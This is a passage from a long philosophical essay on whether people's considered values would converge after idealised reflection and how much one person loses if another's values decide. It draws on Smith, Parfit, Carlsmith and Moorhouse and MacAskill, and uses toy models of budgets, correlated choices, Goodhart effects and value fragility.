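1. When two people dispute whether there is a reason to do something, they are talking about the same thing.
2. What people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational.
3. If fully rational people wanted different things, "a reason" would mean something different for each speaker, and each person's reasons would rest on the accident of what they happened to want.
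4. So there are reasons for action only if all fully rational people would want the same things.

Sobel rejects the third step. Two people can argue about what Ruth has reason to do even if the answer depends entirely on Ruth's desires, just as they can argue about how red wine affects her body. He also doesn't see why a reason can't depend on a preference someone just happens to have. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla has a reason to choose chocolate, whatever other rational people would want. If Smith were right and rational people did not converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

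Even a sound version of the argument would show only that there are no reasons unless people agree. Someone who doubted that people agree could accept the argument and conclude that there are no reasons. Smith therefore needed separate evidence of convergence.

### Arguments that change minds

Smith found evidence in the history of moral debate that fully informed and rational people would value the same things. He wrote that moral arguments tend to produce agreement, and that argument had helped end disagreements that once seemed as entrenched as today's. He thought the best explanation was that people were discovering the same truths. The deliberative poll in Dallas is a small example of views shifting in the same direction, since Democrats and Republicans both turned against the savings bond after hearing the same case.

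But people can come to agree for reasons that have little to do with good argument. Sobel lists several: the arguments contained mistakes, the people who might have objected could not, the audience already shared a moral vocabulary and education, or the speakers were persuasive for reasons other than the quality of their case. To support Smith, a historical example would have to show people from radically different cultures coming to agree because of facts and logic. The Dallas poll does not meet this standard, because its participants came from one country and changed their views about policies.

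Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, describe how a change in Mormon values began with political pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer three explanations for the wider spread of liberal values that do not involve people discovering moral truths. Liberal countries may have happened to industrialise first and win the major wars, liberal values may suit industrial economies, or countries may have conformed in order to trade and avoid conflict. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect people's values to keep converging in very different conditions.

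The philosopher Derek Parfit was more hopeful. In 1984 he wrote that non-religious ethics was still very young, so nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about it as they do about mathematics. Sobel replies that if non-religious ethics is so young, most past moral agreement is poor evidence of whether fully informed people would agree, because so much of it relied on religious authority.

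In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of Kant's ethics, consequentialism and contractualism condemn the same acts. Contractualism bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He compared defenders of these rival theories to climbers going up different sides of the same mountain. He also claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. Anyone who treated disagreement itself as a sign of distortion would make this claim true by definition.

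If Parfit was right about the three theories, philosophers disagree less about which acts are wrong than their nearly even split over those theories suggests. Agreement about which acts are wrong would still leave open much of what people value. Two people can agree that they should never lie or steal, yet devote their lives to different ends.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls used the term "burdens of judgment" for the reasons that reasonable people disagree even when they argue in good faith. Evidence is often complex and conflicting, moral concepts are vague in hard cases, people give different weights to the same considerations, and their life experience shapes those weights. Rawls was describing actual people. Full information would remove the problem of conflicting evidence, but it would not obviously remove differences in how people weigh one value against another.

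### Coherent eccentrics

Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the facts, and his desires are perfectly consistent. Telling him how much his victims suffer would only please him. If such a person is possible, full information and consistency are not enough to make everyone value the same things.

Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational. Sharon Street argues that we find such people hard to take seriously because we haven't imagined them in enough detail, and that someone with strange but consistent values isn't necessarily making a mistake.

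How consistent the man seems depends on the details of the case. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that disputes Street's treatment of the case, describes one of the two interpretations she considers, in which the man's preferences change at midnight. When Tuesday comes, he regrets having scheduled a painful operation for that day. Street observes that his earlier and later selves would in effect be at war.

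These cases are a serious problem for Smith, who needed every possible rational being to agree. They are much weaker evidence about how much people's considered values overlap, because that depends only on people who actually exist. Nearly all human beings could reject cruelty after reflection even if a coherent Caligula is possible. But anyone who expects human beings to agree has to base that expectation on something they share besides rationality, such as similar emotions or upbringings.

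### Smith's second attempt

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, gives up his original case that ideal reasoners would converge on the same values. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each tries to reach reflective equilibrium and carefully considers the other's premises, but Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say that one of them reasoned badly, Smith would need to know which premises deserved belief, and he could not know that without already assuming which values ideal reasoners would share. In 1994 he had blamed such disagreements on intellectual arrogance or groupthink, but he now thinks he had no independent way to identify either.

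His new argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite, for example, successfully lives off its host. Agents form beliefs and act to satisfy their desires, so Smith judges them by how reliably they do what they have most reason to do. An agent could fail because its later desires conflict with its present ones, as the Tuesday man's do on Tuesdays, or because other agents interfere. Agents would be more reliable if they all wanted everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone doing so. Smith concludes that every ideal agent has these two desires and that anyone without them is open to criticism.

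Caligula could accept that agents would be more reliable in a world of mutual help and still see no mistake in wanting others to suffer. Smith would answer that this makes him a defective agent, but Caligula has no evident reason to care about that standard. Even if Smith's conclusion were true, ideal agents could still differ greatly in what they value. They would have to balance the two shared desires against their other desires, and Smith does not show that they would all strike the same balance.

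### Walkers who start together

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in a Forethought essay that people may agree today partly because they have done little moral reflection. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, whatever directions they take. But if they each walk 100 miles in directions that differ by only one degree, they will end up about 1.7 miles apart, compared with 17 centimetres after the first 10 metres.

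The essay also models reflection as a random walk, in which each person's views repeatedly change direction at random. The expected distance between two people then grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection would put them 10 times as far apart.

In both versions the walkers separate because nothing draws them together. Suppose instead that each period of reflection moved people a tenth of the way towards some common view and then added a random step. If two people started at that common view, the typical distance between them would grow only to about what five periods of purely random steps would produce. If they started far enough apart, reflection would bring them closer. Good arguments or conversation might provide such a pull, so it matters that Yudkowsky imagines people maturing together. The analogy gives a good reason not to treat present agreement as evidence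 of future agreement, but it doesn't show whether reflection is more like wandering or heading for the same place.

### If there are moral truths

Moorhouse and MacAskill think reflection is more likely to lead people to the same moral beliefs if moral realism is correct, but they doubt that shared beliefs would lead to shared motives. The moral truth might be very different from anything people now want, and might even seem alien to them.

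Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate by themselves. If they don't, everyone could believe that they should give much more to charity and still not want to. That shared belief would not add to the overlap in considered values, because considered values are what people care about. If moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, people might avoid finding out what they ought to do, as some now avoid lectures about charity.

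People may also decline to act on what they would conclude after reflection. Someone who wants to buy their partner a birthday present may suspect that, after countless years of thought, they would no longer see any justification for favouring their partner over a stranger. Forethought's essay suggests that many people would buy the present anyway. Others might limit their reflection, asking advisers how best to serve their religion or the environment but not whether they should.

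### Free parameters

Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect full agreement if there are no moral truths independent of what people think. They describe ethics as having many "free parameters", questions that neither facts nor logic can settle. These include what makes a life go well, whether anything matters besides the welfare of people and animals, how much of one good is worth giving up for another, and whether each additional amount of a good matters less than the last. Two people with a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions would have only a 35 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten.

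There are also free parameters in how to reflect. Carlsmith's example is Giovanni, who has three convictions:

- it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit;
- it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child;
- there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Giovanni cannot consistently keep all three convictions, and would give up the third. Someone else who held them might give up the second instead and start donating. Both would have the same information and be equally consistent, but one would end up caring much more about distant strangers. People can also differ in how much they trust intuitions compared with simple principles, and in how far they are willing to move from their original views.

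An anti-realist could expect agreement if there were one correct way to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people usually reject moral realism because they doubt objective standards of this kind exist, so they should be just as doubtful that there is an objectively correct way to reflect.

### Two converts to classical utilitarianism

Two classical utilitarians, who believe that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering, could still disagree about what to create. Some of their disagreements would be factual, such as which kinds of brain produce a given experience most efficiently. But they could also disagree about what counts as pleasure and which experiences contain the most of it. One might favour deep calm and the other the excitement of discovery, even if both knew exactly what each experience was like.

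Even if people agreed that pleasure is valuable, they might not value the same experiences. Quenching a great thirst, enjoying music, working out a hard problem and knowing that your child is happy are all pleasures, but Parfit found no distinctive quality that they share. Technology might also make possible experiences that nobody has ever had. The essay argues that, with so many possible experiences, shared human preferences are extremely unlikely to lead two people to choose the same one as best.

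In a footnote to Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the reply that everyone prefers experiences that attract them and avoids those that repel them, so the two converts could aim for whichever brain states attract people most. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that people value some experiences that don't attract them in this way, such as leaving their comfort zone, and some that are unpleasant in other contexts, such as intense exercise or sad films. These examples show that attraction and value can differ, but not how often they do.

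The 2025 essay reports a different reply from some commenters on the argument, who expected that after reflection they would want other people to get what they want, for its own sake, especially people who are similar to them now. Two such people could have different tastes and still support each other's aims, much like Smith's ideal agents. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is a reason to expect some convergence, but warn that both people might change beyond recognition. They compare the hope to a six-year-old's certainty of staying best friends with a classmate forever.

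They also doubt a common middle position, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. They think shared human preferences are too imprecise to lead everyone to the same ideal future. Something that affected all thinking beings would push more strongly toward convergence, for example if anyone who had a good experience could directly perceive that it was good. They therefore think it more likely that convergence is either almost absent or extends well beyond humanity.

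This conclusion depends on how exact the agreement has to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, and they think few possible futures are nearly ideal. Shared human preferences might be far too imprecise for that and still lead most people to rank kindness above power. How much anyone would lose because of the remaining differences is a separate question.

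### One person with many ideal selves

Carlsmith argues that one person may have many possible ideal selves, which want different things. Reading the same books or having the same experiences in a different order might lead someone to different values. It may also be unclear which experiences an ideal self should have had. Suppose a novel with no false statements or errors of logic turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learned this might regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing, but if they read it and became an egoist, they would regard the change as an insight.

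Full information might produce a self that the original person could not understand. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. In Yudkowsky's terms, this imagined self is at a long distance from the present one, and it is hard to tell whether he has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

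People cannot easily settle this by choosing their own method of reflection. They may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value, and they could choose a method that locks in a mistake. Asking which method their ideal selves would approve would not help, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might approve of the brainwashing.

If each person has several possible ideal selves, the overlap between two people is not a single number. Suppose that Ruth and Daniel could each end up with either of two sets of weights, depending on the order in which they considered the arguments. The table shows each set of weights, as points out of 100 for each value, and the house plan that scores best with it.

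| Possible self | Freedom | Family | Fairness | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth A | 50 | 30 | 20 | Sell and divide equally |
| Ruth B | 30 | 45 | 25 | Keep the house |
| Daniel A | 20 | 50 | 30 | Keep the house |
| Daniel B | 45 | 35 | 20 | Sell and divide equally |

The overlap coefficient is 70 points for Ruth A and Daniel A, and 95 for Ruth A and Daniel B. It is only 80 for the two versions of Ruth, so Ruth A is closer to one version of Daniel than to the other version of herself. In two of the four pairings, Ruth and Daniel would choose the same plan. A researcher could report the average overlap, which is 85 if all four pairings are equally likely, but the theory doesn't specify how likely each one is.

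The selves may still have a good deal in common. All four give at least 20 points to freedom, 30 to family and 20 to fairness. Carlsmith likewise doubts that many of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or producing as much helium as possible, and he can reasonably reject such aims without knowing which self he would become. A commenter on his essay suggests idealising in small steps, with the person approving each step before taking the next, but admits that even simple steps involve value judgments.

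Carlsmith also denies that people are bound by what their ideal selves would want, even if all those selves agreed. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and choose a different ideal. If Carlsmith is right, some of what a person values after reflection depends on choices they have not yet made, and no study of their present views could fully reveal it.

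## How much would one person lose if another's values decided everything?

A person could lose almost nothing or almost everything if someone else's values decided everything, even if the two cared about much the same things. The loss depends on which options are available, how quickly people have enough of each good, and whether one person needs something that the other ignores. Several writers argue that people's values would diverge sharply if someone pursued them to extremes. Their examples show that this is possible, but nobody has measured how likely it is. People who share power can often trade, and each may then get most of what they want.

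### The share of achievable value

Suppose Ben makes a decision and Ada has to live with the result. Ada's share of achievable value compares what she gets with what she could have had by deciding herself:

share = (Ada's value of Ben's best outcome − baseline) / (Ada's value of her own best outcome − baseline)

The baseline is the value Ada places on a reference outcome that counts as getting nothing. If her share is 100 per cent, she loses nothing by letting Ben decide. If it is negative, his choice leaves her worse off than the reference outcome would.

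The baseline can completely change the answer. When Ruth and Daniel, the executors, had to decide what to do with their friend's house, each would have chosen the plan the other liked least. The table shows how much each would keep if the other decided.

| Baseline | Ruth's share | Daniel's share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero on the scale of worth | 71% | 75% |
| Own least favourite plan | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the three plans | −108% | −137% |

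The figures in the first row mean little unless zero stands for something definite, such as the house burning down. In discussions of humanity's future, zero might be an empty universe or the world as it is now, and that choice can determine whether a given future looks poor or excellent.

Two people need not lose the same share of what they want when the other's values decide. Suppose Ada wants one acre of a 100-acre site to be a garden, and Ben wants as much garden as possible. If Ben decides, he makes the whole site a garden and Ada gets everything she wants. If Ada decides and lets a builder have the other 99 acres, Ben gets 1 per cent of the garden he could have had.

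### Dividing a budget

Suppose Ada and Ben both care about their town's parks and libraries. Ada gives parks a weight of 0.6 and libraries 0.4, and Ben's weights are the reverse. One of them will divide the town's budget, and the baseline is spending nothing.

If every pound adds the same value as the one before, Ada and Ben would each spend the whole budget on their favourite. Ada's own plan is worth 0.6 to her, and Ben's is worth 0.4. Under Ben's plan, she would therefore get 0.4/0.6, or 67 per cent, of the value she would get under her own.

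People usually get less from each further pound. Suppose the value of each good rises with the square root of the spending on it, so that four times the money brings twice the value. The best split is then in proportion to the squares of the weights. Ada would spend 69 per cent of the budget on parks and 31 per cent on libraries, and Ben would do the reverse. Ada's plan is worth 0.72 to her and Ben's is worth 0.67, so her share is 92 per cent. With square-root returns, there is a general formula for any two lists of weights a and b:

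share = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

For Ada and Ben, this is 0.48/0.52. The weights haven't changed, and Ada loses much less only because she and Ben now both want some of each good.

Ada could also care about something that Ben ignores. If she gave 0.3 to parks, 0.2 to libraries and 0.5 to concerts, and Ben spent nothing on concerts, she would keep 54 per cent, because she could still enjoy the parks and libraries. But suppose she uses a wheelchair and cannot enter a park or a library without a ramp. If Ben spends nothing on ramps, her share is zero however well he funds everything else, because the other goods are worth nothing to her without ramps.

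### Choosing among many options

People often have to choose from a list of separate options instead of dividing a budget. Suppose Ada and Ben each score every option, and we rescale their scores so that each person's average is 0 and standard deviation is 1. Suppose also that the scores are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell-shaped curves and any weighted sum of the two does too. If their correlation is ρ, then

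Ada's score = ρ × Ben's score + a remainder unrelated to Ben's score

Ben's choice of favourite doesn't depend on the remainder, so the remainder averages zero for the option he picks. Ada therefore gets, on average, ρ times Ben's score for his favourite. Their scores follow the same curve, so her own favourite would on average score as high for her as his does for him. So when Ben chooses, she gets on average a fraction ρ of what her own favourite would have given her, measured from the average option. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) credits the underlying result to the statisticians David and Galambos.

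The number of options cancels out of the fraction, but it still affects how much Ada loses. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8.

| Number of options | Ada's average score for her own favourite | Ada's average score for Ben's favourite | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 80% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 80% |

These figures are averages over many decisions. In a single decision with 100 options, Ada's score for Ben's favourite would typically be about 0.7 above or below the average of 2.01, so his choice would rarely be worse for her than an average option.

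If the options vary equally and independently in how well they serve each value, ρ has the same formula as the share with square-root returns. For Ruth's and Daniel's weights it is 0.82. Although they rank freedom, family and fairness differently, each would keep 82 per cent of the possible gain over an average plan if the other chose from a long list of such plans. They did far worse with their three actual plans because the one that served freedom best served family worst. Competition between goods also lowers the correlation between Ada and Ben. It is 0.92 if options vary independently in what they offer parks and libraries, but 0.14 if the two have a correlation of −0.9, which means that options good for parks are nearly always bad for libraries.

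### Heavy tails

Ada keeps the fraction ρ only if extreme scores are as rare as they are on a bell curve. Two strangers whose heights add up to over four metres are probably both tall, but if their wealth adds up to over a billion dollars, one of them is probably extremely rich and the other probably isn't. Wealth has a heavy tail, meaning the chance of exceeding a given amount eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the amount grows.

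We can split Ada's score for each option into a part she shares with Ben and a private part, and split Ben's score the same way. If the shared part and the two private parts vary independently, Ada gains from Ben's choice only through the shared part. How much she gains therefore depends on whether his favourite option stands out for what they both value or for what only he values.

The mathematics comes from research on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here Ben's score is the measure and the shared part is the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that as the choice becomes more and more selective, the average shared score falls to that of an option picked at random if the private part's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the shared part's. It also proves that the average shared score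 rises without limit if the private part's tail is lighter than an exponential curve and the shared part has no upper limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that grew into the paper, explains that when both tails are light, an extreme score on one part alone is so unlikely that the highest-scoring options do fairly well on both. When both tails are heavy, those options get almost all of their score from one part.

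In the normal case, Ada's gain rises without limit as the list grows, but her share stays at ρ. Her share approaches 100 per cent only if the shared part has a heavier tail than both private parts.

For example, suppose the chance that an option scores above x is 1/x³ for a heavy-tailed concern and 1/x⁶ for a lighter-tailed one. Among a million options, the highest score will be about 100 on the first concern and about 10 on the second. If the shared concerns have the heavier tail, one option scores about 100 on them, and both people will probably choose it. If the private concerns have the heavier tails, Ben picks an option that scores about 100 on his own concerns and is otherwise ordinary, while Ada could have had one that scored about 100 on hers. If the shared concerns, Ada's and Ben's all have the same heavy tail, Ada keeps on average half of what she could have gained over an ordinary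 option, but about half the time she gains almost nothing.

A simulation in El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, shows that two scores can be highly correlated even when the top choice on one does very badly on the other. The researchers scored 100,000 recommendation algorithms by how well they would satisfy a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. Two versions of the score, which differed only in how easily the user's tastes were assumed to drift, had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm on the second version scored 56,539, while the algorithm that came top on the first scored only 986 on the second, less than 2 per cent as much.

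Ben's choice can also leave Ada worse off than an average option would if the shared and private parts aren't independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that dependence doesn't change the basic pattern when everything is normally distributed and the shared part varies more than the private one. But they constructed a heavy-tailed example in which the options with the highest private scores tend to have the lowest shared scores. In that example, the shared score falls towards its minimum as selection becomes stricter.

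Nobody knows which of these cases describes two people choosing among possible futures. Kwa and colleagues tested two AI models that score text quality and found scores consistent with light tails, but that is very indirect evidence about human values.

### Distances between reward functions

AI researchers have a related problem when they compare reward functions, which score each step an AI system takes. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance measure called EPIC. It first removes differences that cannot affect which behaviour is best, such as giving a reward early instead of at the end. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two functions over a chosen set of steps and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance runs from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for opposite ones, and a correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of 0.20.

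A small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss. In 2023 Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced STARC, a family of distances that account for how actions change the environment. Suppose Ben's reward function replaces Ada's. Her loss, as a fraction of the gap between her best and worst achievable results, is at most a fixed multiple of the STARC distance between their reward functions. This gives a minimum for her share, measured from her worst result, but the minimum is uninformative if the multiple is large. Both distances require a complete reward function for each person, so researchers cannot yet apply them to people's considered values.

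### Is value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind that never got bored might replay a single perfect experience forever. A mind that cared about feelings but not their causes might always feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends, while doing neither. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

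The missing values in these examples work like Ada's ramps, because without them everything else loses its worth. But giving a value little weight is different from giving it none. Suppose the value Ada gets is the square root of the product of spending on buildings and spending on ramps, so that she would spend half the budget on each. If Ben spends nothing on ramps, she gets nothing, but if he spends 5 per cent of the budget on them, she gets 44 per cent of the value she would get from her own split. Yudkowsky's examples are therefore a much stronger warning about a mind that lacks a human value entirely than about a person who cares less about it than you do.

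The researcher Katja Grace doubts that omissions are the right kind of error to consider, even for machines. She points out that you could call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but AI systems that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose.

*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once someone has specified them fully. A decision maker who maximised the sum of your values and some unrelated aim would still produce a good world by your standard, provided that losing one unit of value matters little to you. This holds if the unrelated aim can add at most one unit to the sum, because the decision maker would never give up more than one unit of your values to serve it. It doesn't hold if the unrelated aim can grow without limit. A reply to the post adds that people produce a lot of things they aren't trying to maximise,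 such as carbon dioxide.

Some people, such as the minority of philosophers who would enter the experience machine, seem to lack values that Yudkowsky considers essential. If they also thought, even after reflection, that everyone else should live in one, a future they designed might contain almost nothing he values. But someone who would enter the machine may be willing to let other people stay out.

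### Ordinary and extreme cases

People with strongly correlated values will usually have different favourites when there are many options. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) gives the example of grip strength and arm strength, which are correlated, although the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. He thinks concepts such as happiness behave similarly. Everyone learns the word from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Two people might agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about who is happier but disagree about whether people are happier in Finland, where they rate their lives highly, or in Costa Rica, where they feel more positive emotion.

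Alexander argues that moral systems also agree on ordinary cases because people built the systems to fit those same cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who base morality on rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, he suggests, utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would mean everyone singing praises forever in giant cubes made of semiprecious stones.

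He doubts, however, that "tails coming apart" is the right description. The person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, but a believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable rather than second best. He instead suggests a comparison with the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, where several lines share a route through the city and then run to opposite ends of the map.

The many-options calculation supports his doubt. If two people's scores remain as highly correlated at the extremes as elsewhere, and have light tails, their favourites will differ but each will still do well from the other's choice. They would lose nearly everything only if their scores agreed less among extreme options than among ordinary ones, or if their private concerns had heavier tails than their shared ones. Alexander's examples make such a drop in agreement plausible, but they involve systems that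 each pursue one principle without limit. Most people hold several principles at once. Alexander wants to follow two such principles, and finds the extreme outcome of either repugnant. Two people with mixed values like his might both prefer a moderate future, and could have more in common with each other than either has with a single-principle system.

### Would people be paperclippers to each other?

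Writers on AI risk often imagine a machine that is given the wrong goal and turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether most people would be "paperclippers" to one another if each could rearrange the universe to suit their own values. The usual argument for fearing the machine is that two sets of values can agree over a familiar range of outcomes but become unrelated over a far larger one. If they do, the outcome that is best by the machine's values would be no better for us than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith observes that nothing in this argument limits it to machines.

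The loss looks large for some pairs of people. Classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, whereas negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, might prefer it empty. An egoist could lose everything if another egoist's values decided, because each cares only about themselves. People also want things for their own families and communities, and those wishes may remain after reflection and be hard to satisfy.

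Without a limit, the argument implies that you could trust only yourself with the future, because nobody else's values exactly match yours. Your own values may also shift when you read a book or fall in love, so it leads to the absurd conclusion that you could trust only yourself at this very moment. Carlsmith doesn't accept this. He thinks that a great many people would do far better than paperclips, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a good place to live. He dislikes the idea of a universe of experience machines, but thinks even that would be worth sacrificing a lot for if the alternative were paperclips. These are his impressions, but they illustrate how a future can be far from someone's ideal and still far above the baseline.

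He also thinks we should be wary of asking how much we would like a universe that someone else designed. Society has never relied on everyone wanting the same things, partly because checks and balances keep any one person from having unlimited power. Much of the danger therefore comes from one agent deciding everything. But spreading power out is not enough if nobody who has it cares about what you value. If power were split between agents that cared only about making staples and agents that cared only about making thumbtacks, the world might still be worthless to you, even though no single agent controlled it.

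### Agreement about means

People with very different values now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are worth having. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in the Forethought essay that much of this agreement is about means. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure diseases, because illness gets in the way of pleasure and of satisfying desires. After that, they may want different things. The first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would see as a loss.

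Suppose two people both value health and wealth, and today's options differ mainly in how much of these they bring. If this shared part of their scores has a variance of 9 and each person's private part has a variance of 1, the correlation between their scores is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the remaining options might differ mainly in the private parts. If the variances are then 1 and 9, the correlation is 0.1. With bell-shaped scores, letting the other person choose would give each person 90 per cent of the gain from choosing for themselves today, but only 10 per cent later, even though nobody's values had changed.

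The loss looks smaller when each future is compared with today's world. Both people would benefit enormously from the end of disease and poverty, and would disagree only about what to do next. Moorhouse and MacAskill instead compare each future with the best possible one, and by that standard the later disagreements could account for most of the value at stake.

### Trade and threats

When two people share power, each can often do better than if the other decided everything. With square-root returns, an even split between parks and libraries would give Ada and Ben each 98 per cent of what they could get by deciding alone. People who care about different things can also gain from what philosophers call moral trade. In the Forethought essay, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so he starts recycling in return for her promise to stop littering, and both think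 the world is better as a result.

The potential gains from trade are largest when one side is easy to satisfy. Suppose two groups each control 500 of 1,000 galaxies. One group wants a pleasant, familiar utopia and needs only the Milky Way for it. The other wants as much happiness as possible and values every galaxy equally. If each group keeps its own half, the second gets 50 per cent of what it could have. If they trade, the first group gets everything it wants and the second gets 99.9 per cent.

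Groups can also gain by making things that both of them value. If one group cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. If these beings were 90 per cent as blissful and 90 per cent as wise as possible, each group would get 90 per cent of the value it could get from all the resources, instead of the 50 per cent it could get from its own half.

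Similar values do not always make trade easier. Two people who both care about worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because one act of worship cannot serve both gods. Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains are especially unlikely between groups that both want to use as many resources as possible, each in its own very particular way. Great wealth might make such groups more common, as people satisfy their modest wishes and turn to unlimited ones. It would not necessarily make people more generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of the income their fortunes could earn.

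Trade also depends on who has power and what the rules allow. If only a few people hold power, some values may have nobody to bargain for them. A majority could ban something it cares little about, even though a minority would have given up a great deal to keep it. Advanced AI could remove other obstacles to trade by finding deals that people would miss and making contracts that nobody can break.

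Threats could destroy much of what people gain. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether he complies or refuses, he may think the world worse than if she had never existed. Threats could do great damage even if they were rarely carried out. Suppose people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does 50 times as much harm, by Bob's standard, as a unit spent well does good. Even if the other 99 per cent went exactly where he wanted, he would be left with 49 per cent of the best possible total (99 − 50). If the harm were 100 times as great, he would be slightly worse off than with nothing.

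Moorhouse and MacAskill have not studied threats in depth, and little has been published about them, partly because discussing threats may encourage people to make them. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be worth less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through the arguments about convergence and trade, he raised the figure to 5 to 10 per cent. These figures are his personal judgements of how good the future would be by the correct moral standard, not estimates of how much one person would keep if another's values decided everything.

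## What could support or refute a particular estimate of shared value?

The claim that two people's considered values overlap by 80 per cent is neither true nor false until someone says what the 80 per cent measures. Even then, much of the evidence offered for such figures is weak. There are good evolutionary reasons for people to share the same basic emotions and motives, but they can still weight them very differently. Whether someone would let a stranger decide the future depends on trust as well as values. Most published figures measure something other than how much considered values overlap.

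### Turning a percentage into a claim

The figure depends on the measure. For Ruth and Daniel, the two executors, the overlap between their points is 70 per cent. Each would keep 82 per cent if the other chose from a long list of varied plans, but nothing if the other chose from their three actual plans, with each person's least favourite plan counted as zero.

The figure also depends on whose values it compares. An average of 80 per cent could mean that every pair of people shares 80 per cent of their values, or that 80 per cent of pairs share all their values and the rest share none. Comparing people at random may be the wrong approach for questions about the distant future, because some people will have more say than others. Forethought's essay suggests that people who care about later generations may gradually come to own more of the world's wealth, because they save more.

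An estimate also depends on the kind and amount of idealised reflection. Two people might hold similar values after a year of reading and conversation but not after a million years. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, with different starting points and methods. A person could then compare the variation among their own results with the distance between their results and someone else's.

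An estimate can also combine the probability that people's values would converge with the share of values they would have in common. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that people would converge completely, and otherwise expects no overlap, might report an overlap of 80 per cent, even though they would be surprised to find two people who shared 80 per cent of their values.

If Ruth and Daniel spent a year studying the same material separately, and each then scored 1,000 ways to spend a charity's money, a researcher could test the claim that their values largely overlap. The claim might be that, by Ruth's scores, Daniel's favourite would achieve at least 80 per cent of the improvement over spending nothing that her own favourite would achieve. If 200 randomly chosen pairs did the same and the average was 50 per cent, the claim would be false for people in general. An average of 85 per cent would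 support it, but only for a year's reflection and for the kinds of things charities do. It would reveal little about future options that nobody has yet imagined.

### The argument from common biology

One reason to expect high overlap is that all humans have much the same brain. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, asked how human nature could be universal when every person's genes are different. They answered that a complex adaptation, such as an eye, takes many genes to build. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so if those genes varied from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit the full set.

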